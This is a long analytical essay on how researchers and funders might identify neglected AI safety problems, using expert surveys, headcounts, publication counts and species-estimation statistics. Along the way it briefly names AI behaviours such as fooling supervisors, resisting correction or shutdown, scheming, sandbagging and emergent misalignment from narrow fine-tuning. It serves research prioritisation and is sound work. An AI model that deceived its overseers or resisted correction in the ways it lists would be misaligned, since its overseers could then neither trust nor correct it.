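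Cotra compared AI developers to drivers in fog who are heading for a cliff, with piles of gold along the way. Clearing the fog lets them drive faster towards the gold but also see the cliff. McLean became convinced that better understanding is good on average. The comparison supports this view only if drivers who see the cliff turn away from it. Wei Dai's critics questioned much the same assumption when they doubted that company leaders would wait for safety problems to be solved.

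Ben Cottier named a different danger, that regulation might slow careful countries more than reckless ones. Few of the answers McLean reports deal with false reassurance, perhaps because of how he framed the question.

The participants were much more willing to see harm in the field's past. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, although safety concerns had helped motivate their founding. Adam Gleave said the safety community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". If several experts believe that earlier well-meant work backfired, their confidence in the strategies they now favour deserves some caution.

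### Forecasts that depend on a policy

A more direct approach is to ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is if a government adopts a certain policy, and how likely it is if the government does not. The difference between the two probabilities should indicate how much the policy would help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends linking forecasts to strategic choices in this way, because a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast alone about which actions would change it.

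The Delphi study did something similar with its two scenarios, but the mitigation scenario is too vague to score. In 2030, people could reasonably disagree about whether governments and companies had made "pragmatic" efforts. A forecast about a named law would avoid this problem.

The forecasts would still be hard to score because only one of the two conditions can come true. If the law passes, nobody will find out what would have happened without it. Even the forecast for the condition that comes true is hard to judge from a single outcome.

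A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead. Governments may be more likely to pass a law when the danger is already high. Suppose the world is equally likely to be in a dangerous state or a calm one:

| State of the world | Chance the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 80% | 16% | 20% |
| Calm | 20% | 3% | 4% |

The law reduces the risk from 20% to 16% if the world is dangerous, and from 4% to 3% if it is not. But if the law passes, the world is probably dangerous, so the correct forecast is 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 3% = 13.4%. If it doesn't pass, the correct forecast is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4% = 7.2%. Someone who compared these forecasts would conclude that a helpful law nearly doubles the risk. Forecasters should therefore be asked what would happen if the government adopted the law for reasons unrelated to the danger, such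 as a lottery. Real laws do not pass by lottery, so there is rarely a clean way to check the forecasters' answers.

Researchers can solve both problems when they control who gets the intervention being tested. The 2025 biology trial described earlier had one group with AI and one without, so researchers could score the forecasts for both groups. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. They clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

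Forecasters could also be tested on the early steps in a policy's theory of change. For example, they could predict how many serious incidents companies will report if a particular reporting law passes, and do the same for similar laws in many places. A bad record on such questions would be a reason to give a forecaster's opinion less weight, though a good one would not prove that they can foresee a law's effect on the risk of catastrophe.

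### How far to trust the experts

People who agree to spend hours on AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who decline. Saeri and colleagues warn of this, and part of their panel volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 took part. Only nine of the panellists who named an employer type worked at leading AI companies, whose staff know most about what those companies could realistically do. Everyone McLean interviewed accepted to some extent that AI poses an existential risk. Several of them criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed.

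Experts may also overrate their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people whose papers they had used as examples of each research area, then encouraged respondents to rate only areas they knew. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong sign that good opportunities exist, but one would expect the same result if nearly everyone thinks their own kind of work deserves more money. Because the survey was anonymous, they could not check whether respondents favored their own fields.

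Insiders may rate their own area highly without being biased, since people tend to enter fields they already consider important and may know about opportunities that outsiders have missed. A future survey could ask each person to rate their own area and several others chosen at random. If outsiders who had read a good summary still gave an area much lower scores than insiders did, funders would at least know that its ranking depends on who answered.

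In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI came eighth when all panellists could choose their top three concerns from the full list, but 20th on severity, which only people with relevant expertise rated. The specialists were less worried than the wider group in this case, which is some evidence against a simple tendency for experts to exaggerate the importance of their own subject. However, the comparison is weak because the two questions were different.

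Agreement among experts is good evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Suppose that each expert's error has a correlation of *r* with every other expert's. The average of *n* experts is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With 272 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 3.3, and no number of extra experts would raise it above 3.4. The value of 0.3 is invented, but a sizeable correlation is plausible in a small field whose members read the same papers and work for the same few organisations. Four of McLean's participants thought that people in AI safety do not think for themselves enough, and one said that many were probably deferring to others without realising it. The Delphi method makes the final answers less independent still, because people see the group's views before revising their own. This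 can improve the estimates by spreading good arguments, but it also means that convergence in the last round is weak evidence of knowledge.

There is another reason to be cautious about the panel's estimates of how large the risks are. Saeri and colleagues note that in long-range forecasting, subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do "superforecasters", who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Nobody can yet say which group is right about AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues find their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but with that margin a risk estimated at 20% could be 2%. The panel's ranking would still be sound if it overestimated every risk by the same factor, but it could be wrong if the people rating some risks exaggerated more than the people rating others.

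Experts also rate only the items that organisers give them. The Delphi panel's 24 categories came from existing lists of AI risks, so the experts could not score a danger missing from all of those lists. O'Brien and colleagues did invite respondents to name missing areas. This is an easy way to look for gaps that respondents know about and the organisers overlooked, but it cannot reveal gaps that nobody knows about.

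Expert judgement is most useful where experts have had feedback. People who have built secure computer systems know from experience how long such projects take, so the effort estimates in the security agenda deserve more trust than the workshop participants' views on how much each project matters. A funder could test tractability ratings by spending $10 million on one of O'Brien and colleagues' highly rated areas and having independent reviewers judge after two years whether the promised progress had happened. Repeating this across several areas would show whose ratings to trust on what research can achieve, but not on whether that research would prevent a catastrophe.

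## Counts of who works on what

A more direct way to look for neglected problems is to count who is working on them. Someone lists problems, counts the papers, people or money devoted to each, and treats those with low counts as candidates for known gaps. A count measures effort, so it can't show whether the work helps or whether more of it would. The result also depends on how the counter divides up the field and on which organisations disclose what they do.

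### The size of the field

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best-known headcount, estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

Taken at face value, the number of people doing technical work grew by 26% a year and the number doing non-technical work by 71%. Part of the non-technical growth probably comes from a wider search in 2025. About 290 of the roughly 490 non-technical workers on McAleese's 2025 list are at organisations founded by 2022. If the 2022 count of 100 were complete, those organisations would have nearly tripled in size in three years.

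McAleese had not published a 2026 edition by June. The curve he fitted to his technical figures rises by 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate, it would have about 1,300 workers by September 2026.

To make the list, McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated their staff numbers. One academic objected that this misses the many people who do similar research outside AI safety organisations, especially in universities. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought the list overcounted the centre's staff, because McAleese had counted 25 people there when perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. One version of the list also includes Apart Research twice.

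Safety staff at companies are even harder to count. McAleese put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40. Six months later, the data company Glass.ai put the figure at 119, according to Parmy Olson's Mint column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. It counted broadly, including temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low, but none offered a better figure. Anthropic said its safety work was spread across all its key teams.

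Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. But it estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at these companies, work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model until its answers improve. Much of this work also makes the model a better product. The field could therefore have 600 technical workers or well over 1,000, depending on whether making a commercial chatbot follow instructions counts as safety work.

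### Agendas for each problem

The *Shallow review* sorts a year of technical work into research agendas, each of which can include many papers and organisations. The reviewers then guessed which of 13 problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the resulting counts, including these:

| Problem | Agendas |
| --- | --- |
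| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligent system could hack its software supervisors | 13 |
| Systems have reasons to resist correction or shutdown | 6 |
| Somebody else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Actions that would prevent a catastrophe may require dangerous AI | 1 |
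| Plans that would prevent a catastrophe may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

Twenty-four agendas address the difficulty of specifying values, and six address resistance to correction. This may be a real gap, but agendas vary enormously in size. Hundreds of people work on iterative alignment, while McAleese's list includes organisations with only one or two people, so the six agendas could easily involve more work than the 24. An agenda also counts towards a problem even if it is very unlikely to succeed.

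The *Shallow review* lists only three agendas that address the danger of somebody else deploying an unsafe system first, but it leaves out policy. Many of the roughly 500 non-technical workers in McAleese's estimate work on this problem.

The two problems at the bottom come from the view that preventing a catastrophe takes a decisive action with the help of powerful AI. Researchers who reject this view have little reason to work on either. The 13 problems come from a list that the researcher davidad wrote in 2023, and the site describes them as "noncanonical" and as reflecting one view of the field.

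According to the review's *Methodology* page, the reviewers collected papers that mentioned terms such as "AI safety" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 researchers, posts from two online forums, and links from newsletters and social media, for a total of more than 3,000 links. They used a language model to help filter and sort the links, but it systematically missed relevant work, so they also went through the filtered links by hand. They spent about two hours on each agenda and later asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

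The final version has about 800 links, up from 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The reviewers say they "looked harder and the field has grown", so the increase can't be used to measure the field's growth.

The reviewers also tried to include early and obscure work, but admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can already write a paper about. If Wei Dai is right that the illegible problems matter most, the review probably misses some of the most valuable work. The reviewers warn against treating an omission as strong evidence that a paper or researcher is unimportant.

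### What companies publish

An earlier study looked for gaps in the work of three leading companies. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in the one category that fitted it best:

| Approach | Papers |
| --- | --- |
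| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design, for example through formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning, or removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms, or models with deliberately planted faults | 1 |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 |
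| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. Universities and non-profits already had the last two approaches on their agendas, but Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on them. Even counting papers is error-prone. The researchers had to correct an earlier version because a fault in their code had excluded some relevant papers.

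Companies have several reasons not to publish safety research. A paper on defences against misuse may help attackers get around them, and a method that also improves a product may help competitors. Staff may also have more important work to do than writing papers. Delaney and colleagues note that these reasons apply more to some subjects than others. Interpretability research, for instance, is safer to publish than some work on defeating attacks. Counting papers therefore overstates interpretability's share of companies' safety work.

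To correct for this, Delaney and colleagues also considered whether companies would want to do each kind of research to benefit their reputations, comply with regulations or make their products more useful. Companies will fund training on human feedback without encouragement because it improves their products. But the researchers did not expect companies to become much more interested in model organisms, safety by design or interactions between systems, and suggested that these areas might progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists or academics.

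For model organisms, this now looks too pessimistic. Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI have since trained such models for the auditing and reward-seeking studies described earlier. Work on control also grew quickly. The *Shallow review* lists 22 works on it, though that count is not limited to companies. A funder who relied on the 2024 table in 2026 would have directed money to areas that were already less neglected than the table showed.

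### How categories create and hide gaps

No standard list of AI safety topics exists. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, wrote its own definition of the field because it found no authoritative one. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford top its count of articles related to AI safety in *Still a drop in the bucket*, whereas specialist organisations dominate McAleese's list. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), written by a postdoctoral researcher, is by its own account probably biased towards the areas its author knows best.

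Category names can be misleading. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,178 papers on "AI governance research" among 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities. But it defines the term as technical and applied work on safety and reliability. A reader who took it to mean research on laws and institutions would greatly overestimate the size of that field.

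Dividing an area finely can make its parts look neglected. The *Shallow review* lists only three works on testing whether AI systems can copy themselves, but this is one of 12 kinds of evaluation, which together have 183 entries. Deception, scheming and deliberate underperformance have separate categories with 13, 7 and 9 works, although a single experiment may well study all three. If these were merged, the combined category would have 29 entries, and the subject might seem to be getting plenty of attention.

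Counts by broad category can hide neglected topics within a category. Delaney and colleagues put ordinary training on human ratings and debate between AI systems in the same category, the largest in their table. Companies had less commercial reason to study debate because it was too early to help with their current products. If most of the category's 31 papers were about ordinary training on human ratings, debate could have been almost as neglected as control without the table showing it.

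McAleese's list has a different problem because it gives each organisation only one category. It counts all 40 of Anthropic's technical safety workers under interpretability, about a third of that category's total, although the company also works on evaluations, monitoring and training methods. It counts only 11 people under control because it places just two organisations in that category. People who work on control at Anthropic or a government institute are counted in other categories.

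Some apparent gaps result from what a count leaves out. The *Shallow review* mostly excludes misuse, and it lists six works on evaluating whether models could help with weapons of mass destruction. Experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey ranked tests of this kind second among the areas with enough ratings. Comparing the two without knowing about the exclusion would suggest a serious gap.

### Advocacy, animals and legislation

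Dickens argues that policy advocacy is neglected compared with technical and policy research. He considers all three necessary but thinks far too few people draft legislation or try to get it passed. He cites an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, based on LinkedIn data, that governance researchers outnumber governance advocates three to one.

McAleese's non-technical list has about 80 people in advocacy, 160 in research and 220 in "governance". That is twice as many researchers as advocates, or almost five times as many if governance is counted with research. Governance doesn't fit neatly into research or advocacy, since it includes both the European AI Office, a regulator, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is mainly a research institute.

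Advocates are a minority in every version of the count, so Dickens is probably right that advocacy receives less effort. But nobody knows the right ratio. A legal proposal may need years of research but only a few people to promote it. McAleese estimated that ControlAI, which ran the campaign described earlier among British lawmakers, had only ten staff.

Funding is harder to count than people. Arb Research does not compile funding figures, and Dickens says he made no serious attempt to estimate how much goes to research and how much to policy and advocacy. Rethink Priorities' summary of his report still gives some rough shares, including less than 5% of AI safety resources for work on how AI will affect animals, but these are best treated as impressions.

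Adding up policy budgets could be misleading even if the figures were accurate. Dickens thinks AI companies' policy spending is mostly counterproductive because they mainly lobby against safety regulation. Including their lobbyists in a count would make policy look better supported than it is, since those lobbyists work against others in the same category.

The case for working on animal welfare also depends on values. Dickens assumes that animal welfare matters and argues that AI could entrench factory farming or end it. Someone whose only goal is to prevent human extinction would leave this problem off the list. Counting how many people work on each problem can't settle who is right.

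Rethink Priorities asked Dickens for a broad review of the field, but he narrowed it to advocacy and animals, partly to save time and partly because he thought he had the best chance of finding good projects there. His report makes a plausible case that both areas are small, but it cannot show that they are the most neglected, because he did not examine the others in the same depth.

### Resilience

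Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, instead favour a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment is only one part, and call societal resilience "the most neglected component today". One reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They present this view as one of the four theses behind their new research organisation, STABL, not as the result of a count. They also have an interest in the conclusion, since STABL plans to work on resilience.

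An international group that met in Singapore in May 2026 made a similar shift. Its more than 100 contributors, from companies, governments, universities and civil society, publish an agreed set of priorities for technical research. The 2025 version had three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. In 2026 the group added societal resilience as a fourth, arguing that growing numbers of misuse incidents and malfunctions showed prevention was not enough. Its other priorities include safeguards for models that anyone can download and tests that still work when a model recognises them.

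This supports the view that resilience is important, but the group was setting priorities, not measuring how neglected it is. A headcount would vary widely depending on who counts as working on resilience. Few of the organisations on McAleese's list specialise in it, but the Singapore group's examples include patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. If everyone who protects computer networks or prepares for epidemics counts, resilience already has far more people than the rest of the field combined. It would be more useful to know how many of them are preparing for what AI might do, but nobody seems to have counted.

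### Work that falls between safety and ethics

AI safety researchers have traditionally focused on loss of control and future catastrophes, while AI ethics researchers study discrimination and other present harms. If the two groups seldom work together, both may overlook problems that span the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for this divide in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. They classified the papers using 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. Only 609 papers used keywords from both lists. In a network of authors who had written at least two of the papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. The connections between the groups were fragile because 5% of papers provided more than 85% of them.

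The divide may be less sharp than this suggests. Just over half of the authors in the network used terms from both lists. A paper also counts as purely about safety if it contains no ethics term, so the choice of keywords affects how separate the fields appear.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to judge how far 3,536 papers from one field engaged with the other. The model placed 95.4% of them in the category "disengagement", which the paper defines as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scoring doesn't test for intent. A paper about a new way to read a model's internal activity would fall into this category because it had no reason to discuss the ethics literature.

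Their comparison of subjects is more useful for finding gaps. Both fields work on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so a separate count for each field would understate the total effort on these problems. Ethics researchers have done much more on injustice and existing harms, and safety researchers on the risks of future AI abilities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that both fields can miss important issues where they meet, and want researchers to define shared problems together. They also think the fields benefit from some distance, because separate communities can pursue different ideas.

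### When an area is small for good reason

An area with a low count may already get as much work as it should. The approach may be unpromising, or the research could do harm, for example by showing attackers how to defeat a safeguard. Delaney and colleagues warn that their count alone can't identify good funding opportunities, because it doesn't account for either possibility or for whether a particular funder is well placed to support the work.

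Some areas need action more than further study. The Singapore group regards the science on AI-generated images of child abuse as comparatively mature and sees getting companies to adopt common standards as the main obstacle. A funder who paid for more papers on the subject because there were few new ones would overlook that obstacle.

Other areas may be small because nobody knows how to make progress on them. Dickens mentions the welfare of digital minds, AI-enabled coups and the risk that humanity acts on mistaken moral beliefs. He considers these problems important but does not recommend projects on them because he sees no way to solve them before AI transforms society. That is reasonable for someone choosing projects to fund now, but it can keep a problem neglected, because people may see how to solve it only after they have spent time looking for a way.

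A small team may also be enough. Olson notes that one person was the main author of the 84-page document that sets out how all of Anthropic's Claude models should behave. Adding 20 authors might not improve the document, though Olson takes its having one main author as a sign that the company invests too little in safety. In the same column, she reports that a core team of about a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding.

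People who stopped working on a problem may know why so few remain. Arb Research keeps a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, and has already contacted people from many of the agendas without recent output to check whether it had missed anything. A funder could ask these people why they stopped. The agenda is probably a real gap if they ran out of money while making progress, but there may be good reason for so few people to work on it if they found that the approach could not work.

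## Estimating what every list has missed

A count of who works on what can cover only problems already listed. To judge how much is missing, people can look at how often important problems have turned up late, or borrow the methods biologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Both approaches give good reason to think that today's lists are incomplete, but neither reliably estimates how much is missing.

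### Problems that turned up late

Between January and April 2025, researchers published detailed accounts of three problems that are now prominent in AI safety.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, government and other key systems, to the point of existential catastrophe. Ordinary incentives could drive this loss without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability. By August 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) included gradual loss of control among the catastrophic risks. A year later, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) still described such scenarios as a new class.

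In February, Betley and colleagues reported *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational.

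In April, the research organisation Forethought published a report on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power without needing soldiers and officials to cooperate.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues also checked whether other researchers expected their result. They showed them a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, according to a statement by Betley and colleagues quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). This is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many would believe they had expected the result. Some people in the field had long thought that training would generalise in strange ways, but nobody could tell from that which strange behaviour to test for.

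The other two problems were less of a surprise. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected published lists of AI risks, and some of the oldest contain broader versions of both. *Gradual Disempowerment* also builds on work from 2018 and 2023 about AI's influence on single parts of society. One early list included AI welfare, the question of whether people might mistreat AI systems that can suffer, but almost nobody followed.

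| Problem | Earlier or broader version | Detailed account | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual disempowerment | Loss of human agency, on a 2016 list | January 2025 | Several related papers the same year |
| Emergent misalignment | Goals that carry over badly from training, on a 2023 list | February 2025 | Further experiments by July 2025 |
| AI-enabled coups | Concentration of power, on a 2018 list | April 2025 | Karnofsky discussed hidden loyalties in models in July 2025 |
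| AI welfare | On a 2016 list under that heading | 2024 | A place on only one later list in the repository, in 2025 |

Someone relying on the lists available in 2024 would have known that AI might concentrate power, but might not have thought to check models for secret loyalties. Whether a problem counts as unknown therefore depends on how detailed a list must be to be useful. DiGiovanni's argument about unawareness raises the same difficulty.

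These four cases can't give a rate of discovery, because they are a selection rather than a full record and because the number of people looking has grown. Nobody could have observed emergent misalignment before capable models existed to train, so its late discovery does not show that earlier researchers were careless.

A late discovery may also turn out to be minor. The importance of emergent misalignment is still unclear. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found it in models trained on odd but harmless preferences. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of their coherent responses were misaligned, which is similar to the rates from some malicious training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but the apparent improvement came largely from differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*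 (2026) concludes that emergent misalignment is still hard to measure reliably.

### Crucial considerations and Wei Dai's list

Some discoveries change what people should do about the other problems on a list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an idea a *crucial consideration* if taking it into account would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts. Gradual disempowerment may be one. If the argument is right, humanity could lose control of its future even if researchers stopped AI systems from pursuing hostile goals. Dai's argument about legible problems would be another, since it implies that some successful safety work raises the risk. Emergent misalignment probably isn't one, because it mainly gives alignment researchers another fault to study.

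Dai's own list of problems he has tried to make legible covers a lot of ground that most other lists leave out. It includes:

- open questions in philosophy, such as the foundations of ethics and of decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose;
- weaknesses in particular proposals, such as designing an AI that accepts correction;
- dangers that come from human nature, such as people whom AI-granted power corrupts;
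- strategic difficulties, such as winning an AI race while taking enough care.

The last entry is the problem of illegible problems itself. Dai thinks AI systems' competence at philosophy is still largely illegible, and therefore neglected, although he has often written about it.

Everything on Dai's list is now a known gap, but the list gives us reason to doubt that even a large collection of published lists is complete. Slattery and colleagues sort AI risks into 24 subdomains. Concentration of power fits easily into one of them, but the foundations of decision theory do not fit easily into any. If Dai is right about what matters, dozens of lists can agree with one another and still leave out some of the most important problems.

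### Capture-recapture

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch. If half of the second batch has marks, the first batch probably contained about half of all the fish. When the batches have *n*₁ and *n*₂ fish, and *m* fish are in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

This is the simplest form of *capture-recapture*. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used it to estimate how many faults a large program contains and how many academic articles exist on a topic.

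Suppose one group lists 20 AI risks, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first group found 10 of the second group's 15 risks, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all risks, there would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different risks, so five would be on neither list.

The calculation assumes that the groups worked independently, that every risk was equally easy to find, and that the set of risks stayed the same. According to *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021), such assumptions are hard to check because nobody can observe the cases that every survey missed.

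### Good–Turing

Another method uses the items that turned up only once. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his work with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. If *n* observations include *f*₁ kinds that appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

To see why, suppose we take one observation out of the sample at random. Its kind will be missing from the rest only if that kind appeared once, and the chance of picking such an observation is *f*₁/*n*. The next observation should have roughly the same chance of being a new kind. If a naturalist has seen 200 butterflies and 12 species appeared only once, the next butterfly has about a 6% chance of belonging to a new species.

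One of the first uses of such methods was to study butterflies. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) describes how the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping them in British Malaya and then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find if he went back. Eriksson distinguishes this question from two others: how many species exist, and whether the next specimen will be a new species. The answers can be very different. If thousands of species are extremely rare, the next butterfly will almost certainly belong to a known species even though most species remain undiscovered.

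Statisticians later treated Shakespeare's writings as a sample of the words he knew. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) reports that their models were consistent with his knowing at least 35,000 more words than he used.

### Software faults and failures of AI agents

Software testers face a similar problem when they decide whether to release a program. *STADS* (2018) treats automated testing as a search for new species and uses such methods to estimate the chance that the next test input will reveal something new.

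*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good–Turing formula to reports from people who try a program before release. The paper tests the formula on simulated programs where the true chance of meeting an undiscovered bug is known. With 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimated chance averaged 8.1% and the true chance averaged 7.7%, so the estimate was slightly cautious on average. But it was at least as high as the true chance in only 57% of the simulations, so a single estimate does not guarantee safety.

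The nearest application to AI safety is *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, November 2026), which proposes a way for developers to tell when they have tested an AI system enough. A developer who checks an ordinary estimate after every test could stop when it happens to be too low. Li and colleagues therefore built an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

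They tried it on 5,001 real sessions with AI coding agents. An AI model had helped sort the failures in those sessions into 538 kinds. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. That is a lot of testing for a fairly weak assurance, although developers with many users could collect the data quickly.

Like an incident record, this method counts only the failures someone recognises, and many of the problems that worry Dai would go unnoticed. The tests also have to resemble real use, or differ from it in a way the developer knows, so the method cannot cover situations that will arise only with much more powerful systems.

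### How far lists of AI risks overlap

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture or Good–Turing estimate for lists of AI risks. A rough attempt is possible because Slattery and colleagues record which of their 24 subdomains each list covers. By March 2026 their repository contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents. A typical document covered eight subdomains, and none covered more than 20. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the documents, risks from interactions between AI systems in 7%, and AI welfare in 3%.

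Slattery and colleagues did not make the calculations that follow, which are only illustrations. Applying the capture-recapture formula to pairs of lists gives wildly different totals:

- Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published lists in 2024 and 2025 that each cover 11 subdomains and share 10. The estimated total is 12.
- Hendrycks and colleagues' 2023 list of catastrophic risks covers six subdomains, and a 2022 list by Clarke covers those six and three more. The estimated total is nine.
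- The Hendrycks list shares only three subdomains with a 2022 list by Weidinger and colleagues, which covers 13 and concerns language models. The estimated total is 26.

The first two estimates must be wrong, since other lists show there are at least 24 subdomains. The third is closer, but mainly because one list concentrates on catastrophes and the other on everyday harms. If those two lists had shared one subdomain instead of three, the estimate would have been 78.

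The older lists allow a test of the Good–Turing formula. The repository's five lists from 2016 to 2020 cover 17 of the 24 subdomains. If each subdomain on each list counts as one observation, there are 33 observations, and six subdomains appear only once. The formula gives an 18% chance (6/33) that the next observation would be of a new subdomain. The two lists from 2021 contain 24 observations, of which five (21%) were of new subdomains.

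This prediction is surprisingly good, though with so few lists it may be luck. It also benefits from hindsight, because Slattery and colleagues designed the subdomains after reading the later lists. Estimating the total from the same data works less well. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing to situations that machine learning systems have rarely encountered, mentions a formula by the statistician Anne Chao that gives a minimum for the total. The formula adds *f*₁² / 2*f*₂ to the number of kinds already seen, where *f*₂ is the number that appeared exactly twice. Seven subdomains appeared twice on the five early lists, so the minimum is 17 + 36/14, or about 20. That minimum is valid, but the actual total is at least four higher. No list in the repository included interactions between AI systems until 2024.

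Repeating the exercise with all the lists gives an absurd Good–Turing estimate of zero, because every subdomain now appears at least twice. Slattery and colleagues had revised their categories until every relevant risk fitted into one. Emergent misalignment would probably count as another example of "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which the lists already covered. Someone who instead treated every difference in wording as a new risk would find that most risks appear only once, and conclude that the next one will almost certainly be new. The estimate therefore depends more on how finely people divide up the risks than on how much they have missed.

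### Why the estimates usually come out too low

People who write risk lists read one another's work, and copying makes a set of lists look more complete than it is. In the extreme case, two identical lists of 20 risks give an estimated total of 20 × 20 / 20 = 20, as if nothing were missing. Slattery and colleagues found 13 of their first 43 documents by following citations to and from other documents, so many of the writers had probably read the same earlier lists.

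Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, found much heavier copying among developers. Of the documents they collected for AI models on the Hugging Face website, 64,116 had a section on risks. 96% of these sections were exact duplicates, although most were a standard template left unfilled. Counting each document as an independent opinion would be a serious mistake.

A similar error occurs even when nobody copies, because some problems are easier to notice than others. Suppose there are 40 problems. Half are obvious, and each has an 80% chance of appearing on any list. The other half are obscure, and each has a 10% chance. Two people who work independently will each list about 18 problems, and about 13 will be on both lists. The formula estimates the total as 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. Together they have listed about 23, so they would conclude that only two are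 missing, when in fact 17 are.

More lists would help find problems that have a 10% chance of appearing on each list, but not those that almost nobody can see. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (2014) uses rabbit trapping to explain the difficulty. If some rabbits are much harder to trap than others, no amount of data can rule out that many have never been caught.

Eriksson gives an even worse case, in which all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. AI risks may sometimes cluster like this. If AI systems turned out to be conscious, for example, people might recognise a group of problems about ownership, copying and deletion all at once. Lists written before anyone took the possibility seriously would contain no evidence of how many such problems there were.

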